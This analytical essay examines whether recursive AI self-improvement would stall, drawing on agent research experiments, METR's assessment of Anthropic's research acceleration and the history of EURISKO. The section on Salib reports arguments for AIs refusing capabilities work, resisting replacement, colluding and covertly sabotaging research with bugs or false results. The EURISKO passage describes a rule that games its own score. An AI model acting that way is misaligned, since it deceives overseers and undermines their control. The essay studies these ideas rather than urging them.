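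The successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine leave less of the process fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent that codes well may not produce descendants that do. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the procedure for generating modifications editable too, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets the evaluators evolve. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) explores whether agents can choose which changes to keep by inspecting the code, without scores from test tasks.

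Most of these programs rewrite the scaffold but don't change the model inside it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that such a system must level off if the unchanged model sets a fixed limit on quality. If quality can't exceed 1 and a system has reached 0.6, its future gains can total at most 0.4, so they must shrink towards zero. Using many copies of the model in different roles doesn't avoid the limit, and a growing scaffold avoids it only if the gain per round stays above some minimum. A laboratory would need to know how high the limit is for a particular model, but the theorem gives no way to find out.

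The gains from rewriting a scaffold may also be less impressive than they look. *Dalek* cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues that gave automatically evolved scaffolds and simpler systems the same feedback and computing budget. The evolved scaffolds didn't consistently do better than systems that just spent more computing power on each task, and their advantages carried over poorly to new tasks.

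Laboratories can train new models, which these programs could not do. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left training out because it takes so much computing power. Their experiment shows that feedback can work over dozens of rounds, but the fact that systems improving only their scaffolds level off is weak evidence that a loop that retrains its models would too.

### Lossy self-improvement and the novelty bottleneck

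Lambert accepts that AI is already improving itself, but expects much of the gain to be lost. Explosive growth requires that models keep improving themselves, that each improvement is bigger than the last, and that friction doesn't build up. He thinks friction will build up and undermine the other two conditions. Automated research does well at optimising a single number, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Each added agent also helps less. One researcher can gain a lot from directing three or four agents, and some can handle 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert compares the present excitement to that around AutoML, which aimed to automate model design when he was a doctoral student but never changed how he worked.

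Lambert expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. In Ord's equation that is an r of 0, which is a slowdown rather than a stall. Some of the friction also comes from people, and it could disappear if AI took over directing agents, because the number of tasks a person can invent in a day would no longer matter. Lambert expects AI models to run into the same problem soon enough, but he doesn't estimate at what scale.

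Liang puts a related idea into mathematical form. A task consists of E decisions, and a fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, and also check the output, correct errors and break the work into pieces. If each of these jobs grows in proportion to the task, total human effort is

$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)E$$

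where the three c's are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the work. A better AI reduces the amount in brackets, but twice the task still takes twice the effort. In Liang's simulations with 30% novel decisions, a more capable AI that caught most of its own errors cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. Effort stayed proportional to the size of the task.

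Liang concedes that this essentially restates the assumptions, which already make every part proportional. More surprisingly, the model predicts that human effort keeps growing in proportion to the size of the task until the AI can handle everything, then drops to a small fixed amount, with no stage in between. Liang calls this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong. The most likely exception is an AI that learns during the task. If the chance that a decision is novel fell to 1/t by the t-th decision, the person would have to specify about 7.5 decisions in a task of 1,000 decisions and only about 8.2 in a task of 2,000.

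The model describes AI that carries out people's intentions, and Liang explicitly excludes AI that pursues its own goals. When the paper turns to recursive self-improvement, H comes to mean the thinking that a person or the AI has to do in sequence. Each insight behind a new architecture builds on the one before, so extra copies of the AI can't speed up this work, but faster thinking can. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person would finish a year of such work in under four days. The novelty bottleneck therefore stops an autonomous AI only if the AI can't produce the insights at any speed, in which case the obstacle is again a missing idea.

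### Could the AI remove the obstacle?

An AI capable enough to reach one of these obstacles might also be capable enough to work on it. If data is scarce, learning from less data becomes the most valuable research problem, and the laboratory can put thousands of automated researchers on it. If chips are scarce, the same researchers can look for experiments that need less computing power. Shortages also attract investment. Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way," and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

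This is a good reply when the AI lacks something other than research skill. It is weaker when the AI lacks ideas or judgement, because the AI would have to use a failed search method to find a better one, and use poor judgement to decide whether its judgement had improved.

Poor judgement need not be permanent, though. Without outside help, human scientists corrected many bad theories and standards over centuries by comparing predictions with results. An AI that can run experiments could do the same, provided it notices when an approach has failed, which agents did not do in the research tests Salvaggio describes. A full stall is therefore most likely where judgement matters and clear results are rare, such as in choosing a long-term research direction.

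### A stall by choice

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI could know how to build a better successor and have good reason not to. When he writes that an AI "wants" or "fears" something, he means only that it would act as if it did. The argument has five premises:

1. Any level of ability is compatible with any goal, so a more capable successor won't automatically share the goals of the AI that built it.
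2. Self-preservation and resources are useful for almost any goal. A successor with different goals would therefore compete with its maker, and would probably win.
3. Alignment, which means getting a system to have the goals that its maker intends, is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.
4. An AI will understand this danger before it can improve itself, and will be able to improve itself before it can solve alignment.
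5. AIs that want to avoid self-improvement can cooperate to prevent it.

Salib concludes that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide, and resume once they have solved alignment. This would be a stall rather than a halt because the AIs would choose it themselves.

An AI could copy its own goal into its successor and still fail to align it. Salib gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips. If its goal rewards only the clips it makes itself, a copy of the goal will reward the successor only for the successor's clips, and the two become rivals. Even if both share a single reward for all clips, the first AI may have learned in training to value bending metal, because bending earned the reward. The successor may discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting, which would make it a dangerous failure by the first AI's standards.

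In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce, and it learned to collect every key. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Such learned goals are spread over billions of numbers inside a model, so an AI couldn't simply find its own goals and copy them into its successor.

Salib infers the order in which the abilities arrive partly from what people can do. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain the danger too. But explaining a danger is different from acting on it, and the fourth premise requires an AI whose understanding of the risk affects what it does. Models that can explain the danger already write code that goes into building their successors.

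One objection is that the AI may solve alignment. *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for a very fast takeoff) argues that AIs would be strongly motivated to solve alignment and keep it solved, and could leave parts of the work to their smarter successors. Salib agrees that a solution would end the stall, but expects it could take a long time because the AI would have to find the solution without first becoming more capable.

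But the AI might not wait for a full solution. Suppose it rates the future at 10 if it builds a successor that shares its goals, at 3 if it carries on as it is, and at 0 if a system with other goals replaces it. Building a successor is then worthwhile if the chance of shared goals is above 30%. If there is also an 80% chance that people will otherwise replace the AI with a system that has other goals, carrying on is worth only 0.6, so any chance of shared goals above 6% is enough. Salib points out that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. He treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is also a reason for them to take risks with self-improvement.

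The AI might also limit itself to changes that leave its goals alone. It could run on faster chips, write itself better tools, or make temporary copies that it deletes after each task. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, though he thinks a large increase in speed could still change an AI's priorities. Copies could become rivals if each one's goal refers to itself. Even so, the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores without changing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. An AI that confined itself to such changes could keep improving for some time. If the limit on scaffold-only improvement applies, it would eventually have to choose between stopping and training a new model. This approach would let the AI become more capable before it chose to stop, but may not prevent a stall.

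Finally, people may build a new model without asking the existing one. At present, laboratories make that decision, and the existing model does parts of the work. Salib allows for this, and warns that people could push AI to superhuman ability themselves. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that AIs have reason to refuse such work, but concedes that the argument is very likely insufficient for current systems, which lack agency and have limited autonomy. Even if later models did refuse, laboratories could retrain them or use others. This is the strongest of the three objections as long as people control training, because an open refusal delays the next model only if nearly every capable system refuses.

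Salib answers that AIs might cooperate better than people do. There would be few of them at first, they might be able to show one another their code, and identical copies could expect one another to make the same choice. They might also resist in secret, by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results that lead researchers into dead ends. It would look to the researchers as if the system had run out of ideas, but giving it new ones would not restart progress.

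## How far today's research loop depends on people

Nobody knows how far today's models would get if the staff of an AI laboratory left them to build a better successor on their own, with the same chips and budget. There are two kinds of relevant evidence. Researchers have had agents work alone on single research projects. The laboratories have also published figures on their own research loops, in which people and models work together, and METR spent 11 weeks examining the one at Anthropic.

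### Agents left alone with a research question

Most tests of AI research give an agent a number to improve, such as a small model's training speed, and a program scores the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research that has no such number. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the authors could judge the work closely because they had spent months on the same question.

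The experiment used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The first was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The second was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and the task was to find a way to detect when new data differs in kind from the old.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, more credit for graphics chips (GPUs), its own computer and access to the open web. It could also start subagents, one of which saw only the finished paper and reviewed it by the conference's criteria. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The authors gave it the question but no hints about promising approaches. People intervened during the runs to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable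 rewrite.

The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the literature reviews impressed them, the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and a few minor findings interested them. The agents also did all the engineering. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, the agent found and fixed the fault. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

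The problems began when the first ideas failed. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using experiments too small to settle much. Although it had 110 hours left before the original deadline, it never changed course again and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

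Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never accepted a draft from either agent, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again, though they could have given the question to a new subagent that knew nothing of the failed approach. When one outside tool gave a more favorable assessment than the others, both agents gave it too much weight. Both finished with more than half of their API credit unspent.

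These agents arguably had a way to tell good work from bad. Their reviewer was too lenient, mostly returning "weak reject" for papers that the authors rejected outright, but it was right that the papers weren't good enough. The agents could not work out what to do about it. They also lost track of their instructions as the days went by, breaking rules they had acknowledged about exploration time and paper length. Such lapses would have much more time to build up in a loop that ran unattended for months.

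Kirgis and colleagues also tried using an AI to improve the agents. After some pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the results and full logs and asked it to change the scaffold to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and replaced some rules of thumb with others, and the main problems remained. This was a very small attempt at recursive self-improvement, and it failed because the model repairing the system had the same faults as the system. But Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, which may have contributed to the failure.

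Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon, which could have affected how they read the logs. But another model had similar failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the tables question in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and also produced a weak paper with no new contribution. However, it found and used a real set of shifted data, while the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial sets.

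Some AI-written papers have done better with reviewers. One of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop in 2025, and Intology's system Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of another conference that year, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence of research ability. A developer can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones, and reviewing is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

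In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI reportedly ran a test that was more open-ended than improving a known metric but less so than original research. Agents had 3,000 GPU-hours to reproduce a training method they hadn't seen, and the best of them reportedly achieved about 35% of its gains. If those figures are right, agents can find a useful part of a real research advance by themselves. But they had an advantage over the original researchers, because the people who set the task already knew there was something to find.

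### What the laboratories report

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its post *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct this work and still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

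That is a lot of help for a system that would have to run by itself. If half of such tasks need a person, and a project has ten of them in a row, only about one project in 1,000 would finish without help. This estimate is too pessimistic if people often intervene just to save time, or if an agent that fails can try again. It is too optimistic in leaving out the tasks that failed even with help. OpenAI's next goal is a model that can do research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it.

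Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude leads the work and people supervise it. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and people still supervised all of the work Claude led.

Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to make these ratings. In the NeurIPS experiment, the reviewing subagents overrated work by the same model, and Claude might likewise overrate how much it leads. A constant bias would affect the level more than the trend, and a rise from almost nothing to 26% is hard to explain by bias alone. However, the index can't predict what would happen without people, because a project that Claude leads may still depend on a supervisor who steps in twice at the right moments.

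Measures of output have risen faster still. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the figure implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. These figures are for people working with AI, so they can't show how the same agents would do on their own.

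### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines Anthropic's whole research loop. The outside assessors worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access that METR describes as unprecedented. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and of gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and documents on research that agents had done autonomously. They also interviewed about 15 key members of staff.

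The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released.

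METR's overall judgement is less precise than the measurement. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment now think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. Team members disagreed. They had initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power.

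Benchmarks can show that progress sped up, but not why. METR (2026) pointed out in a July note that crediting progress to AI also requires estimating how much human research and training compute contributed. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start to grow faster. It roughly estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and AI's share has grown since then.

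Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of how much AI helps them. According to The Indian Express, users of the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a person can become much more productive without the company speeding up by the same amount.

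Anthropic told METR that the acceleration of AI development comes mainly from AI assisting people rather than from fully autonomous work, though there are signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's findings. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that is right, the research loop would lose those contributions as soon as people stopped taking part.

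METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress within the next 12 months, and found no sign of a significant one in algorithms, computing power for training or experiments, or data. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. This is some evidence against a near-term stall caused by a shortage of chips or data. It is much weaker evidence against a stall caused by missing ideas or poor judgement, because a laboratory whose human researchers supply ideas and judgement wouldn't run short of either.

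The estimate of a doubling could be too high or too low. METR may have overestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to causes other than AI, if gains on easily checked tasks don't carry over to other work, or if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index misses part of the models' real-world effect. The reliance on easily checked tasks matters most to whether people could leave the research loop, because agents already do well alone on those tasks.

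Readers can't check much of this themselves because of Anthropic's redactions, as McCandlish acknowledges. Thezvi infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true of the conclusions as a whole, but METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together.

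Anthropic's earlier statements had been more cautious. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. Brinsa adds that METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

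METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of mid-July. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had warned in its review of the previous risk report that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much research could speed up before full automation. In November, McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace, including where it stands against its safety policy.

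### Whether the feedback could sustain itself

A doubling of the pace does not by itself show that self-improvement has taken off. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI can keep progress speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation isn't sufficient for this if ideas get harder to find too quickly, though some people have treated it as sufficient.

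Cunningham and colleagues' tentative view that the feedback is currently too weak predates METR's report. The list in METR's *Notes* shows that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham were presenting their paper's findings by 22 July 2026. The writer Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in September and put the shortfall at a factor of 5 to 10. Neither he nor Cunningham's group could take account of what METR found at Anthropic.

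A rough calculation shows how far METR's findings should change these estimates. If feedback strength is 0.5, one unit of progress from outside the loop leads to another 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2. In general, if the feedback strength is f and below 1, the loop multiplies outside progress by

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI raised the pace to 1.72, which corresponds to a feedback strength of about 0.42. The ends of the confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, give strengths of about 0.29 and 0.59. If Naam's factor means that feedback strength is only 0.1 to 0.2, the loop should have raised the pace by 11 to 25%, which is less than METR's measurement implies. His estimate therefore now looks too low, at least for Anthropic, but the measurement is still consistent with feedback below 1.

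The data don't confirm that the feedback is below 1, however, because the formula can't give any other result. It assumes that the pace has settled, which never happens when the feedback is stronger. Suppose that outside inputs add one unit of progress every round, and each unit of progress in one round causes 1.2 units in the next. The pace rises from 1 to 2.2, then to 3.64 and 5.37, and keeps accelerating. If each unit causes only 0.5, the pace rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88, and levels off at 2. A laboratory moving twice as fast as before could be levelling off, as in the second case, or just starting to accelerate, as in the first.

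Later measurements could distinguish the two cases if outside inputs keep growing as before. The pace would stay at about double in one case and pass triple in the other. A sudden increase in chips or staff would make the cases harder to distinguish, as would a change in feedback strength, which should rise as AI takes over more kinds of research. METR sees a significant risk that further progress will bring even faster acceleration, but it doesn't claim that the loop would accelerate if outside inputs were held fixed.

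METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic's training compute was still growing. The faster pace came on top of that growth and the work of Anthropic's researchers.

### Faster with people, and without them

METR's estimate gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic would slow down without AI. Predicting what would happen if the people left is much harder, because their contribution can't simply be subtracted.

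A 100-day project would take about 50 days if AI did 55 days' worth of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest. Those figures are in line with what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. AI would account for all of the speed-up, but 45 of the 50 remaining days would go to work it hadn't changed. If that work consists of choosing directions and judging results, and AI can't do either, the project will never finish without people. If it consists mostly of waiting for experiments to run, people could leave and the project might hardly be affected.

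Both versions of the project show the same doubling. To tell them apart, a laboratory would have to record what people do in the remaining time, or give agents whole projects and not intervene. At OpenAI, people still intervene in many successful tasks and set the priorities, which suggests that some of the remaining time is real work. In the NeurIPS experiment, people did not intervene, and the agents completed the engineering but did not answer the research question.

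Checking is another job that would go undone without people. METR found in March 2026, according to its *Notes*, that maintainers of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent agents that had passed the automatic tests. With nobody to reject those changes, a system relying on the same tests would keep them all, and later versions would have to build on them.

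Even so, the models probably wouldn't stop as soon as people left. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents improved parts of AI research by themselves when a program could score the result. Agents at Prime Intellect beat a human baseline for training a small language model quickly. Weco's AIDE² changed the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop, tested the changes on separate benchmarks and kept those that scored better. Agents like these could go on making training cheaper and a laboratory's software faster, and might produce a somewhat better model. They would have trouble when the measurable gains ran low and someone had to decide what to try next.

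How soon the loop would stall without people depends on how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is improving results on known measures. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the proportion, and Anthropic's redactions leave the public little evidence for estimating it. If nearly all of the work is improving results on known measures, today's agents could run the loop for a long time before their poor judgement stalled it. If every new model requires a few good decisions that no benchmark can score, the agents might not complete a single round. In that case, self-improvement without people would never have started, and the progress at Anthropic would be an example of how well people work with AI.

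A middle outcome is more likely today, with some rounds of shrinking gains and then a stall. This judgement is based on a handful of experiments, mainly on the finding that agents built on two companies' models abandoned good questions too early and couldn't recover.

### How long the dependence might last

The agents' failure on open-ended questions is weaker evidence about what agents will be able to do next year than about what they can do today. In the pilot runs for the NeurIPS experiment, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning, and its papers were so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send them to the authors. More reasoning improved the literature reviews and the writing, though the same kinds of failure remained. Agents have also got much better at related tasks. They reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago, and a similar setup with an older model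 built and released a phone app by itself.

Laboratories could also plausibly train agents to do better research by using an AI reviewer's verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning, so that agents learn to produce work that passes review. This requires a reviewer that can reliably recognise good research. The reviewing subagents rejected every draft, and every draft was bad, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Someone would need to give the reviewers a mixture of good and bad unpublished papers and test whether they can tell them apart.

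Other evidence suggests that the problem could be hard to fix. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test at Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex board game and kept notes on what they had learned. After 30 attempts, they had not improved. A system working without people would have to learn from its failures over months. Laboratories can train a new model instead of waiting for the old one to learn, but at present people decide what to train it on.

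Forecasts of when AI research could proceed without people differ by years. In a February 2026 note listed in METR's *Notes*, Kwa used a simple model to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. After METR's report, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected near-full automation as early as the end of 2027, according to thezvi. Todd's method assumes that the work Claude doesn't yet lead is about as easy to hand over as the work it already leads. Laboratories have good reason to hand over the easiest work first, so the remaining work may take longer to automate than Todd's projection implies.

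## Whether people would restart a stalled system

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics with 243 rules of thumb and then got stuck. In 1976 he began work on EURISKO, which grew out of AM and revised its own rules of thumb. Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but that no automated super-mathematicians followed.

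AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by altering that code. For instance, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a more general concept that also makes mathematical sense. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) attributes AM's early success to this close fit between Lisp and mathematics. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to such long definitions seldom produced anything useful. New rules suited to the fields AM was opening up would have helped, but *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown) reports that AM couldn't discover them.

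Lenat wanted EURISKO to discover such rules. It stored rules in the same form as other concepts, so rules could modify rules. The program kept lists of tasks, picked a promising one, applied the relevant rules and recorded the results. Each rule had a score that rose or fell with its usefulness. In one case EURISKO changed an "and" to an "or" in the test for when a rule might apply. The new version passed the test more often but wasn't useful any more often, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules against such changes.

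The program's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat and his colleagues entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, and he supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and turned the differences into design rules. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons, and won the national tournament in 1981. Many of its discoveries were loopholes. A hit could reduce a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982.

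About every 12 hours of machine time, usually in the morning, Lenat went through EURISKO's results, deleted rules he thought wrong or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. According to LessWrong's wiki, he sometimes entered new rules too. The Traveller work took 1,300 hours of machine time, which would mean about 108 inspections. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

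### Restarting the program, or improving it by hand

Lenat's account suggests that his morning inspections mostly saved time. He credits EURISKO with all the innovative designs and with recognising the significance of most of them. He writes that the errors he caught would have wasted a great deal of time before EURISKO corrected them, so he seems to have thought that it would have corrected them eventually. That is consistent with his view that EURISKO couldn't have won alone, because the tournament in July limited the time it had.

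Some of Lenat's other interventions did more than save time. One rule reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Lenat had trouble preventing this because the rules had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally put a small part of the code out of their reach, and that one change protected every later run.

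Lenat had made his biggest repair earlier. From 1976 he had tried to get new rules by letting AM's rules modify one another, with terrible results. Each rule had a condition and an action, some of which ran to more than a page of code. Lenat gradually broke them up into many small parts with fixed purposes, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to three. Modifying the rules then often produced good new ones. This is the nearest thing to a restart in EURISKO's history, because people supplied a better way of writing rules and the program then made progress with it. EURISKO also extended the new language, defining about one new kind of part for every seven rules it found.

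The restart didn't carry over from one subject to the next. Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox write that having to enter new concepts and starting rules for every subject greatly limited EURISKO and led Lenat to start Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts. EURISKO could also run out of tasks within a subject. Its list of tasks for the game Traveller shrank until EURISKO merged it back into the list for games in general. In mathematics, EURISKO considered about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours and found 11 valuable rules, but none that was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

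EURISKO therefore had some ability to improve itself within a subject while Lenat kept it from wasting time, but he had to restart it by hand in each new subject. His 60/40 split is a guess about how much he and the program each contributed to a tournament win, and it doesn't show how far the program would have got by itself. Finding that out would take a run without his inspections, and Lenat doesn't report one.

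For decades nobody else could try it either, because Lenat didn't release the code. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) says that nobody had confirmed his results and raises the possibility that EURISKO was a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues. According to White_Flame in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat said in later years that he had no copy. After his death in August 2023, the code turned up in the archives of Stanford's AI laboratory.

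The recovered code could help settle how much Lenat contributed. EURISKO recorded who or what had created each concept. Its entry for the energy gun, for example, names Lenat and is dated 4 June 1981. If the files from the Traveller runs survive, people could count how many of the useful rules came from the program. White_Flame's title has a question mark after "Traveller", so the files may not have survived. A count would also miss the rules that Lenat deleted, and deleting rules was a large part of his work each morning. Rerunning the program without him would be a better test.

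### An argument in four premises

EURISKO's author knew the program thoroughly and badly wanted it to work. The argument that people would also restart a stalled AI system of the future has four premises:

1. People would notice that the system had stalled.
2. They could find the cause.
3. They could supply what was missing.
4. They would want to.

If each of the four premises were independently 80% likely to be true, the chance of all four being true would be only 41%. Trying again after a failure raises the chance of an eventual restart, but the same gap in people's understanding could cause every attempt to fail.

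### Would people notice?

A laboratory that had left an AI to improve itself would soon notice if new versions stopped getting better. A stall is easier to miss when people are also improving the system, because their work can hide it. Missing the stall wouldn't stop them from helping, but it would make them less likely to work on the real obstacle.

People might also mistake a lull for a stall. Lenat observed that a developing field often seems to stagnate until a burst of discovery revives it, so he designed EURISKO to stay with a topic for a long time. Mistaking lulls for stalls would rarely prevent a restart, but people who stepped in at every lull would waste some effort and might credit their help with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

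If a laboratory kept its system private, its own staff would know about a stall, but an outside expert with the idea needed to fix it might never hear of it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release.

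### Could they find the cause?

AM was about as easy to diagnose as a stalled system could be. It was small, and Lenat, who wrote it, could read all of its code and knew far more mathematics than it contained. Even so, his first diagnosis was incomplete. He thought AM lacked good rules and could find them if he made rules another subject for it to explore. He didn't consider changing how it represented rules until 1979, three years after he started, and he later concluded that a suitable representation was even more necessary than new rules.

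People have an advantage when a system's research is worse than their own, because they can compare its work with what they would have done. In the NeurIPS experiment, the human authors could see where the agents had gone wrong. Working out what in a model's training causes such mistakes is harder, and changing it is harder still.

People can no longer make the comparison once the AI is the better researcher. In interviews by Field and colleagues, a researcher at a leading AI company imagined a system that couldn't explain its achievements to people however hard it tried, just as no one could explain to a 10-year-old how a language model works. People in that position would struggle to tell a dead end from a promising line of research they didn't understand.

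But a system can be better than people overall and still be worse at something that matters. A startup founder in the same study pointed out that today's models are much stronger in some areas than in others, and could get stuck where they are weak. If a stall is caused by a skill in which the AI is still worse than people, experts may be able to spot the problem even though the AI outperforms them at everything else. A stall would be hardest to diagnose if it came after the AI had passed people in every research skill.

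People could also try remedies without knowing the cause. If they tried ten, each with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 65%. If all ten relied on the same mistaken idea, the chance would be much closer to 10%. Lenat's early attempts to let rules modify rules seem to have shared a mistaken idea, because they all left the long pieces of code in place.

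### Could they supply what is missing?

Many AI researchers have doubted that any amount of help could make self-improvement continue indefinitely. Hall (2007) explains in *Self-improving AI* that some of them call the idea of a machine that can improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". For half a century, programs designed to learn and improve themselves had stalled at a disappointingly low level. AM and EURISKO are the usual examples, although Hall notes that, ironically, they came closer than the others to the kind of learning people wanted.

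Two further arguments support the sceptics. The first is that chimpanzees learn a lot but could never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they worked on it, and no known animal, including humans, improves itself at a runaway pace. The second is that a system needs strong built-in assumptions about what it will find in order to learn quickly, and these assumptions limit what it can learn and make it more likely to get stuck.

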